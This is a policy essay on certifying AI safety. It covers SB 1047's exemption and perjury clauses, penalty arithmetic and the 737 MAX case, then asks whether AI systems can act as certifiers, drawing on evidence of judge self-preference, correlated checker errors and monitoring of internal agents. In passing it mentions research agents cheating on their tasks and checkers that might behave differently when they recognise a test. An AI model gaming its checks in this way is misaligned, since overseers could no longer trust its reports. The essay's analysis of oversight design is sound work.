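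The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed the "positive safety determination" a "limited duty exemption" and provided that a developer "may" decide whether its model qualified, where previously it had to. The new name was more accurate, because the old one suggested that somebody had found the model safe when its developer had only claimed relief from certain duties.

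To claim the exemption before training a model, a developer had to forecast the model's capabilities, and the bill offered a way to do so. A model qualified if it would score lower than an existing model on all the relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. The existing model had to be either one that already had an exemption or one below the bill's threshold that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities." Companies behind the leaders could therefore rely on the leaders' testing, but one company's mistake could also spread to others. If company A wrongly exempted its model, company B could rely on A's exemption and company C on B's. The April text had no express rule for what happened to B and C if A's exemption failed.

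Under the bill, a developer that made an honest mistake in exempting its model before training stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had taken the required precautions. But an exemption gave no protection if the developer had ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk or a weakness in its tests. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had already identified it. On a plain reading, this included risks that a rival had found and kept secret, which other developers could not have taken into account.

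The deadline for certificates issued after training was also loose. A developer could submit one up to 30 days after putting the model into commercial or public use, so customers could have had the model for a month before the developer gave the state any reason to think it safe.

### Why the committee removed it

In June 2024 the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption. In its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the committee found it confusing that developers had to assess a model before it existed. It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called this a "catch-22" because developers had to train a model to find out whether it qualified, but could not train it until they had decided whether it did.

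The Chamber was right that a certificate issued before training is a prediction, and there is little evidence on which to base a prediction about a model more capable than any before it. But its complaint was partly wrong, because a developer without an exemption could still train its model if it took the precautions, and could claim the exemption after testing.

The prediction was harder still because it had to allow for later modifications. The committee cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour begins to change after further training on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. If both figures are right, a model can start to change after further training on about one 65-millionth of the original amount of text. Not every change is dangerous,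 but a developer certifying a model before training it would have had to rule out the dangerous ones.

The committee also argued that the bill treated models above the size threshold as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. This argument is weaker, because the threshold was only a rough proxy for danger. The committee wrote in the same analysis that models of that size "may end up being completely harmless".

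At least one supporter of the bill complained that removing the exemption raised costs without making anyone safer. The developer of a large but harmless model now had to carry out the whole safety programme, and a company well behind the leaders could no longer save money by pointing to a stronger model that had passed its tests. The committee answered that the duties applied only to models whose computing cost more than $100 million, and that they broadly matched what developers already claimed to do.

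Both sides have a point, but the complaint leaves out the effect of a mistaken exemption, which would have removed the shutdown plan, the safety protocol and the protections against theft all at once. Without the exemption, a developer that underestimated its model would still have had those precautions in place. A reasonable compromise would have been to allow the exemption only for finished models and require an outsider to confirm the test results.

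The committee used the same amendments to close another gap. The earlier text exempted "derivative" models from most duties and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. A developer could have trained a model, copied it onto different machines and run the copy without certifying anything or following most of the rules.

### What the perjury clause demanded

Developers still faced the threat of perjury after the exemption was removed, because they had to certify each year that they were complying with the rest of the bill. This requirement became one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

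This was wrong, because perjury in California requires a person to state something as true while knowing that it is false. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied to critics that "good faith mistakes are not perjury", and neither are incorrect predictions about a model's performance. Brookings adds that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win convictions, because intent is hard to prove, though it acknowledges warnings that an ambitious prosecutor might have misused the clause.

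The reply to the critics also weakens the case for self-certification. If only a knowing lie is punishable, a chief technology officer who never orders the most demanding test can truthfully swear that she knows of no danger. If anything, the perjury clause gave her a reason to avoid testing. The bill had to rely on other rules to make her test thoroughly, such as the rule in the April draft that ignoring a known weakness in the tests made an exemption worthless.

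In August the legislature replaced the criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, as THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports. Brookings thinks the change may have made little difference, since convictions were so unlikely. That may underestimate the effect of criminal penalties on the person signing, because an executive who faces even a small risk of prison will probably ask her engineers more questions than one whose company would pay the fine.

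### What was left in the final bill

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of the bill between 5 June and 22 August alone, which partly explains why people argued about clauses that were no longer in it. The table tracks the parts about certification.

| Version | What the developer certifies | Penalty for a false statement | Required outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | That it can reasonably exclude a hazardous capability; it must consider this before training | Perjury | None |
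| April 2024 | The same, but claiming the exemption is optional | Perjury | None |
| June 2024, as the committee proposed | That it complies with the bill; no exemption for safe models | Perjury | From 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor before use or release |
| August 2024, as passed | That it complies with the bill, in a statement signed by a senior officer | Civil liability | From 2026, a yearly audit, but no certificate before release |

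The bill that the California Legislature passed in August required developers to set up security, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol before training. Before using or releasing a model, they had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. They also had to keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited use or release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

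That prohibition exempted the use of a model exclusively for training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law. A developer could therefore run a dangerous model to find out how dangerous it was, which ControlAI's British draft does not clearly allow. But the exemption covered evaluation in any environment, so a developer would have had to rely on the separate duty to secure the model to work out how strictly to contain a test.

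Each year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance. The statement had to assess the harms the model might cause and the risk that the safety protocol would prove inadequate. It also had to describe what the officer had done to verify compliance, including the materials she reviewed and any outsiders she relied on. Requiring this description improved on the perjury clause, because an officer who had checked nothing would have had to either disclose that or lie about it.

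The outside audit was a response to a complaint from the bill's supporters. At a media briefing reported in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), one of them said that the public could not let developers "grade their own homework and hope for the best". The final bill only partly addressed this complaint, because it required a yearly audit report but let developers release a model before the audit. The committee's June version would have required an auditor's certificate before release, starting in 2028.

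Commentators disagree about when the attorney general could have sued under the final version of SB 1047. Brookings says the final amendments, which Anthropic had requested, allowed a lawsuit only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, says the attorney general could still seek a court order before any harm, though not a fine. The bill's text supports thezvi's reading, because it limits fines to violations that cause harm or an imminent threat but lists court orders separately, without that condition. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so no court ruled on the question.

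### What a false certificate is worth

A developer that cares only about money will issue a false certificate if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a false certificate is worth $1 billion and the state has a 10% chance of catching and penalising the developer. To deter the developer, the penalty must exceed $10 billion, because 10% of $10 billion is $1 billion. If a court also makes the developer repay the gain, the extra penalty only has to exceed $9 billion, because the developer keeps the $1 billion only if it isn't caught.

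| Chance of a penalty | Penalty needed if the developer keeps the $1 billion | Penalty needed on top of repaying it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $40 billion | $39 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| 50% | $2 billion | $1 billion |

SB 1047's fines were far below these amounts. The bill capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the market price of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30%. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, at the bill's threshold, the maximum first fine was $10 million. With a 10% chance of paying it, the expected cost was $1 million, or a thousandth of the gain. A first fine would have reached $10 billion only for a model that cost $100 billion in computing.

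The chance of a fine would also have been low, since fines applied only after harm or an imminent threat. Suppose a falsely certified model has a 5% chance of causing either, and the attorney general can prove a violation in half of those cases. The chance of a fine is then 2.5%, and the penalty needed rises to $40 billion.

This comparison makes the bill look somewhat weaker than it was. The developer could have owed victims damages and punitive damages on top of the fine, and a court could have ordered a model off the market before it hurt anyone. The gain from lying may also be much smaller than $1 billion. If an honest certificate would only have delayed release by two months, the developer gains two months of profit by lying. At $50 million a month, that is $100 million, the same as the expected penalty from a 10% chance of paying $1 billion.

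Even so, raising the fine is a poor way to close the gap. A company worth $5 billion cannot pay more than that, so to deter it from telling a lie worth $1 billion, the state would need at least a 20% chance of catching the lie, however large the fine. Better detection helps more, and SB 1047 had several provisions that would have improved it, including yearly audits, test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests, and protection for employees who reported violations to the state.

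Personal penalties help too, because the person who signs usually receives only a small part of the company's gain. An engineer with a $2 million bonus at stake and a 10% chance of being caught would be deterred by a penalty she considered worse than losing $20 million, and most people would consider a prison sentence at least that bad. Personal penalties work less well on a founder whose shares might rise by billions. Severe penalties could also frighten honest people away from signing, so they should apply only to those who knew that a statement was false or deliberately avoided finding out.

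### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long used a more careful form of self-certification, in which it lets employees of aircraft manufacturers make some safety findings on its behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees, but they act for the government when they approve a part or a test. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX showed how this arrangement can fail.

Boeing had added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false activation. False readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

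Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that Boeing had evidence against its assumption about how quickly pilots would respond to a false activation of MCAS. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and described the outcome as catastrophic. Boeing did not give the FAA this finding. During development it also increased how far MCAS could move the tail, and important FAA officials did not realise how powerful the software had become.

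Boeing knew more about its aircraft than the FAA did, which supports the premise that the manufacturer knows its product best. The FAA knew too little to ask the right questions. A regulator that delegates most of the work can lose track of which parts it still needs to check.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act kept delegation, because the FAA could not have replaced all the manufacturers' engineers, but gave the agency more control over it. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The agency approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with those employees face penalties. The FAA must also review the safety assumptions behind critical new design features before it delegates findings about them.

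A law on AI could borrow the last of these rules. If the hospital's firm certified its own containment tests, the authority could first review the assumption that the system behaves the same in the hospital as in the laboratory, since every later result depends on it. The law could also require the engineer who signs the certificate to report problems directly to the authority, and protect her from dismissal for doing so. Under SB 1047, the officer who signed for a developer would have acted only for her employer.

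The FAA can compare a new aircraft design with decades of standards and accident records, and a design changes slowly once it is in service. AI models change every few weeks, and there is no agreed way to measure their capabilities. If delegation could fail in aviation, a legislature should expect it to fail more often with AI.

### Developers ruling against themselves

AI companies already decide whether their own models have crossed the danger thresholds in their safety policies. Anthropic publishes its judgements in system cards, the reports it issues with new models, including one for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. At least two of OpenAI's decisions might surprise a cynic. It rated GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level on its scale, and it later shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

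These decisions are evidence that self-assessment is not always a formality, but some are more convincing than others. The Critical rating did not keep Astra off the market, though OpenAI loosens its cyber safeguards only for organisations it has vetted. The rating is also good advertising for a company that sells security tools, because it signals that the model is exceptionally capable. Shelving a model is more convincing, because the company gives up the revenue.

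Neither decision shows how often developers wrongly conclude that a model is below a threshold. A company that makes this mistake has nothing to announce, and outsiders may not find out unless the model does damage. If ten models are over a threshold and their developers acknowledge this for only six, the public sees six responsible decisions and no sign of the other four. To estimate the error rate, an outsider would have to test a random sample of the models that developers had cleared.

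Courts have long given more credit to statements that go against the speaker's interests, and a legislature could treat developers' certificates the same way. If the hospital's firm reports that its system left the permitted networks in five of 3,000 runs, the authority can act on that at once, because the firm had little reason to invent it. If the firm reports no failures, the authority should wait to act until an outside laboratory has repeated some of the runs. Developers would do most of the testing, and outsiders could spend their limited time on the results developers have most reason to misreport.

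## AI systems as certifiers

An outside laboratory could repeat far more of a developer's test runs if AI systems did the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. How far a legislature should rely on such systems depends on the legal consequences of their results.

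Suppose the hospital's security firm needs a certificate that its intrusion system contacts the wrong network in fewer than one run in 1,000. An AI could read the logs of all 3,000 test runs and pass anything odd to an engineer at the laboratory, who decides whether to sign. The engineer is the certifier in this case, and the AI is her tool. Or the statute could grant the licence as soon as an approved AI finds no problems in the logs, which makes the AI the certifier. In the most extreme arrangement, an AI certifies itself or its successor. For example, the intrusion system might certify that its next version will stay inside the permitted networks.

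An AI that only helps with certification can end up making the decisions, because an engineer who has to sign forty certificates in a day will probably sign whatever the AI recommends. A licensing law could disregard signatures that are "nominal or perfunctory", a phrase from ControlAI's British draft.

### Too many systems, too complex for people

The case for AI certifiers is that AI systems are becoming too numerous and complex for people to check, so only other AI systems can do it. According to internal Anthropic figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Another system reviews the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000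 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per 1,000. With 100,000 flagged a week, that implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. At ten minutes per transcript and 40 hours a week, reading 50 million would take more than 200,000 reviewers. Reading only the flagged ones would take about 420, which a large company could afford. People could therefore read much more than they do now, though not everything.

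A certifier can review a random sample of runs instead of all of them, and the sample size it needs depends mainly on the failure rate it wants to rule out. About 3,000 sampled runs without a failure support a limit of one failure in 1,000 runs, whether the system has made 100,000 runs or 100 million. Sampling is much less useful for detecting a fault that appears once in ten million runs and then causes a disaster, so the case for automated review of every run is strong when such faults are possible.

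As for complexity, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint on the company's output. This is evidence that people are slow, and a legislature might accept the delay. Complexity hardly matters for some certificates. An engineer can compare a network log with a list of permitted addresses without knowing anything about the model that produced the log. It would be much harder for her to certify how the model will behave in situations that nobody has tested.

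Even if people cannot check a system, that is no evidence that an AI can. A licensing law can instead refuse permission for any system that nobody can check. Supporters of AI certifiers can fairly answer that refusal also harms people, for example when a hospital's network goes untested. But this is an argument for accepting some risk, and the legislature should decide how much.

### Who certifies the checker?

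An AI that checks other systems is itself a complex AI system. If the law requires a certificate for the intrusion system, it is hard to see why it should exempt the checker. Another AI could certify the checker, but that AI would need a certifier too. The chain has to end with people, end with an uncertified AI, or run in a circle. And if people cannot check complex systems, they cannot certify the last AI in the chain.

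People can certify a tool by its record without understanding how it works, so the regress is weaker than it looks. Police officers rely on breath-testing machines that few of them could explain, because technicians calibrate the machines against samples with a known alcohol content. A laboratory could plant known violations in 1,000 sets of logs and count how many the checker missed. The record is useful only if new cases resemble the old ones and the checker does not behave differently when it recognises a test. Next month's logs from the same intrusion system will probably resemble the old ones, but the behaviour of a model more capable than any before it may not.

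The regress is therefore most serious when each model certifies its successor. Suppose people certify one model thoroughly, each model then certifies the next, and each certification has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that ten in a row are right is about 60% (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). This is probably optimistic, since after one mistake an unsafe model is doing the certifying. People would have to check a model from scratch every few generations to stop errors from accumulating.

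Human certification also has a regress, because someone has to approve the auditors and someone has to appoint the officials who approve them. Legal systems tolerate this partly because people at different levels have different training and interests, so one person has a reasonable chance of noticing another's mistake. AI checkers offer the same protection only if they make different mistakes from the systems they check and from each other.

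### Judges that favour similar models

Researchers already use language models widely to mark the work of other models, which has produced a good deal of evidence on this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge written answers from 39 models, using 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no answer key and marked each answer right or wrong from their own knowledge. The models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which gave the researchers an objective measure of accuracy and a way to compute how alike two models were:

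Similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance term allows for accuracy, because two good models will agree on many right answers even if they have nothing else in common.

Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since a competent judge should give high marks to competent models. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. In one example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked a much smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model scored lower on the multiple-choice version, with 41% to the Llama model's 51%.

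A judge can produce this pattern without favouritism. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) points out that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. An AI checker could pass a dangerous system in the same way, if both treat something dangerous as harmless.

Later work mostly confirms the bias but finds that its size varies. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that judge images as well as text and found self-preference in all of them.

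By contrast, *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found only small effects. Compared with other judges, a Gemma judge raised its own family's win rate by 3.8% and a Llama judge by 2.6%, while a Qwen judge lowered its family's by 2.8%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier research showing that simple comparisons can make a judge look biased when its own family wrote the better answer.

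None of these experiments tested certification, and marking a quiz is very different from deciding whether a system can break into networks. But they give a licensing authority good reason not to let a developer's model check that developer's other models. A standard correction, such as deducting a few points, would not work because the bias differs between judges and is sometimes reversed.

### When two checkers miss the same systems

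A natural response is to use two checkers and refuse a licence if either objects. Suppose each misses 10% of dangerous systems. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If the misses are correlated, the share that gets past both is

Missed by both = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is each checker's miss rate and r is the correlation, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. An authority that assumed independence would expect 10 failures per 1,000 dangerous systems and get 55.

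| Correlation between misses | Missed by both, per 1,000 dangerous systems | Of the 100 that one checker misses, number the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.07 | 16 | 84 |
| 0.34 | 41 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.56 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.5 between judges' errors is realistic for today's best models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their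 errors. By this formula, the three models provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

The results were worse on 300 pairs from a data set about safe and unsafe answers. The three judges' average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation rose to 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge.

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. If a law treated unanimous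 verdicts as conclusive, about one in eleven of the verdicts it accepted would be wrong at that rate. People also disagree about these pairs, so a panel might do better on a clearer task.

Better models seem to share more of their mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus one third by chance. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues report the same trend.

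Accuracy still matters more than independence when choosing checkers. Two checkers that each err 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, are both wrong in about 4.8% of cases. Two that each err 34% of the time with a correlation of 0.2, close to what Hossain and colleagues found for small open-weight models, are both wrong in about 16%. The danger is that an authority will multiply the miss rates as if the errors were independent, announce that only 1% of dangerous systems can get through, and relax its other precautions.

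### Claude rates Claude's share of the work

Developers already use their own models to assess facts that a law might depend on. For *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic had its own models rate how much of its AI research Claude "leads". Claude leads a task when it can complete most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put the share at 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February, based on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

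No legal duty currently depends on that figure. But ControlAI's British draft would restrict automated AI research, and the sponsors of the American bill want to halt it. Under either rule, Claude's ratings could become evidence of whether its developer had broken the law. The developer's incentives would also change, because a high figure, which now helps advertise the product, could stop the company's research under a ban.

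Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce METR's judgement from the published report, and replacing the evaluators with an AI would not solve that. A statute would have to give the licensing authority the underlying evidence.

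### AI that does safety work

AI systems can do useful safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten known faults in language models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the method on three to five public tests of the fault and disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The agent received the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

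For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers compared the agents with 28 people experienced in AI safety, who spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

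In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. By this measure, an AI can help make its successor safer. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which benefits if its models look useful for this work.

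Certifying a system differs from the agents' task because the agents never had to decide what "safe" meant. People chose the faults and set the tests before the agents started. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no goal to work towards when a fault is too new or too rare to have a test. A certifier can't leave those faults out, because the public will assume its certificate covers them.

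A certifier also has less room for error than a researcher. A researcher who tries 150 methods needs only one to work, while a certifier that issues 150 certificates needs all of them to be right. If each certificate independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 150 are right is about 22% (0.99^150 ≈ 0.22).

The study had to rely on AI checkers. An Opus 4.8 monitor approved the agents' code before each run, and Opus 4.8 also confirmed suspected cheating afterwards. It found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, none of which became a reported result. The true rate could be higher because the same model did the research and the checking. This has little effect on the main findings, which rest on separate tests, but a certificate based on such a monitor would have no separate test to support it.

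### Proofs that a small program can check

Mathematical proof is the cleanest way to end the regress of certifiers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that safety claims should rest on a mathematical model of the AI's world, a precise specification of safety, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world. An untrustworthy AI could write the proof, because a much simpler program can check every step. People can inspect and understand that program, so the chain of certifiers can end there.

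For the hospital test, a laboratory could plausibly prove that the gateway never forwards a message to an address missing from the approved list, because the gateway is a small program and the rule is exact. But the proof would not cover a message that switches off a ventilator at an approved address, or an engineer who plugs the system into the wrong cable. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues more broadly that a proof concerns symbols, and that nobody has a model of the physical world exact enough to prove that an AI will not harm people in it.

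Supporters can answer that a model need not be exact if it errs on the side of caution, and that a proof can set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. They can add that ordinary tests also depend on assumptions about the world, which testers rarely write down. These are good points, but someone still has to decide whether the model is cautious enough. If people can't judge that and an AI does it instead, the regress starts again. A licensing law should therefore require proofs for narrow claims about software, such as the gateway's, and require the certificate to list every assumption the proof depends on.

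### Checkers from different developers

Using a checker from another company should at least remove the developer's direct interest in the verdict, but whether it removes shared mistakes is less clear. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, found an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and its panel of 21 judge configurations beat every individual judge. But among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models, so changing the company made no real difference. Kohli's panel roughly tied with its best member on one data set and did worse than the best member on two others.

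Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one worked better, with a correlation of 0.07 between their errors. Suppose the strong checker errs 10% of the time and the weak one 34%, on both safe and dangerous systems, and the authority refuses a licence if either objects. Together they miss about 4.4% of dangerous systems, compared with 5.5% for two strong checkers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding the weak checker therefore catches more dangerous systems than adding a second strong one, despite its higher error rate. But the mixed pair also blocks about 40% of safe systems, compared with 14.5% for the two strong checkers, and most of the hospital's contractors would not tolerate that.

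A law should therefore require evidence that two checkers make different mistakes, not just that they have different developers. The authority could test both checkers on 200 systems it knows to be dangerous. If each checker misses 10%, about 2 systems would get past both if their errors were independent, and about 11 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared errors. Building 200 dangerous systems would be expensive and would need its own exemption, so the authority might have to start with recorded logs.

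### People who recheck a sample

People could recheck some of an AI's certificates, as technicians rechecked auditors' readings in Gujarat. If 20 of 1,000 certificates are wrong and engineers recheck 150 chosen at random, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one wrong certificate (1 − 0.85^20 ≈ 0.96), which would alert the authority to a problem. But they would find only three on average, and the other 17 would remain in force until someone rechecked the rest of the certificates.

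Reviewing a random sample of certificates keeps an AI certifier honest and measures its error rate, but doesn't stop a single disastrous mistake. The authority should therefore review every high-risk certificate as well as the random sample. The engineers who review a certificate should reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's, or they may simply repeat it.

The recheck also needs people who can find the right answer by another method. This is feasible for network logs but much harder for a claim about an advanced model's future behaviour, where the engineers may be less capable than the checker. AI can't reduce their work much. Kohli cites a mathematical result by Dorner and colleagues (2025) showing that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the trusted data needed by more than half. An evaluation that would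 have needed 3,000 human-checked cases would still need at least 1,500.

### An AI that can refuse but not approve

A legislature could let an AI block a certificate but require people to grant one. Suppose 100 systems apply, 5 are dangerous, and human certifiers miss 20% of the dangerous ones, so one gets through on average. An AI that misses 10% then checks each system the people would approve. The average number of dangerous systems that get through falls to 0.1 if the misses are independent, or 0.4 if they have a correlation of 0.5. Either way, the public is safer than with people alone, and nobody has to certify the AI before using it.

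The rule also fits the evidence on bias. A model that is too lenient towards models from its own family will fail to object, which leaves the decision as it would have been without the AI. If a developer's model objects to the developer's own product, the authority should take the objection seriously, just as it should believe a firm that reports its own failures.

The burden falls on safe systems. If the AI wrongly rejects 10% of them, it blocks up to 9.5 of the 95 safe applicants. These applicants need a way to appeal to people who can overrule the AI and who must publish their reasons. The human certifiers may also stop looking carefully and approve any system the AI doesn't reject, in which case the AI is in effect granting the certificates. They should record their own decision before they receive the AI's result.

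The strongest objection to this rule is that it doesn't help people who can't check systems quickly enough. They can't approve a system they haven't been able to check, even if an AI has quickly found nothing wrong with it. That is the right result for new and highly capable models, because a delay does less harm than a wrong certificate, but it is too strict for a security firm that retrains its system every day. A law could let an AI extend an existing licence for a few days after an update if people granted the original licence, the AI checks only the network logs against the approved list, and an independent gateway stays in place.

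### Who answers for the verdict?

An AI cannot pay damages or go to prison, so the penalties that deter human certifiers from lying work only if the law makes a person or organisation liable. When an engineer signs a certificate with an AI's help, she and her laboratory should remain responsible for it. Relying on a tool can be reasonable, but the law should require her to state which tool she used, how often it has been wrong, and what she checked herself. Otherwise she could easily defend a wrong certificate by saying, honestly, that the AI found nothing and she believed it.

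If the statute itself accepts the AI's verdict, no person decides whether to issue the certificate. Suppose an approved AI passes the firm's logs, the intrusion system strays into the scanner company's computers, and the company loses $5 million. The firm followed the law, the authority exercised no judgement, and the checker's supplier may have disclaimed all liability by contract. The scanner company could end up suing three parties that each blame another. The legislature should prevent this by making the body that operates the checker liable to victims as if one of its employees had signed the certificate. That body could then recover its losses from the supplier if the fault lay in the model, and the statute should override any contract term that blocks such recovery.

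If a developer's AI certifies itself or its successor, the certificate should count as the developer's own statement. The developer trained the model, chose its instructions and decided to submit its answer. If the law treated the AI as a separate certifier, a developer could get the legal protection of an outside opinion without obtaining one.

A firm that relied on a wrong certificate should not face prosecution for the test if it gave the checker complete and accurate logs, because the law allowed it to rely on the certificate. If the firm's system caused the damage, the firm should still have to compensate the scanner company, but it could claim the money back from the certifier. The certificate should not protect a firm that knew it was wrong.

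Insurance is harder to arrange for an AI certifier than for a human one. If one AI issues 500 certificates, a single flaw could make many of them wrong, whereas the mistakes of 500 engineers issuing one each will be scattered. At $5 million per faulty certificate, the losses could reach $2.5 billion, far more than a small certifier or its insurer could pay. The authority should limit how many high-risk certificates may depend on the same model. It should also keep a register of the model and version used for each certificate, so that it can suspend all the affected certificates on the day someone discovers a fault.
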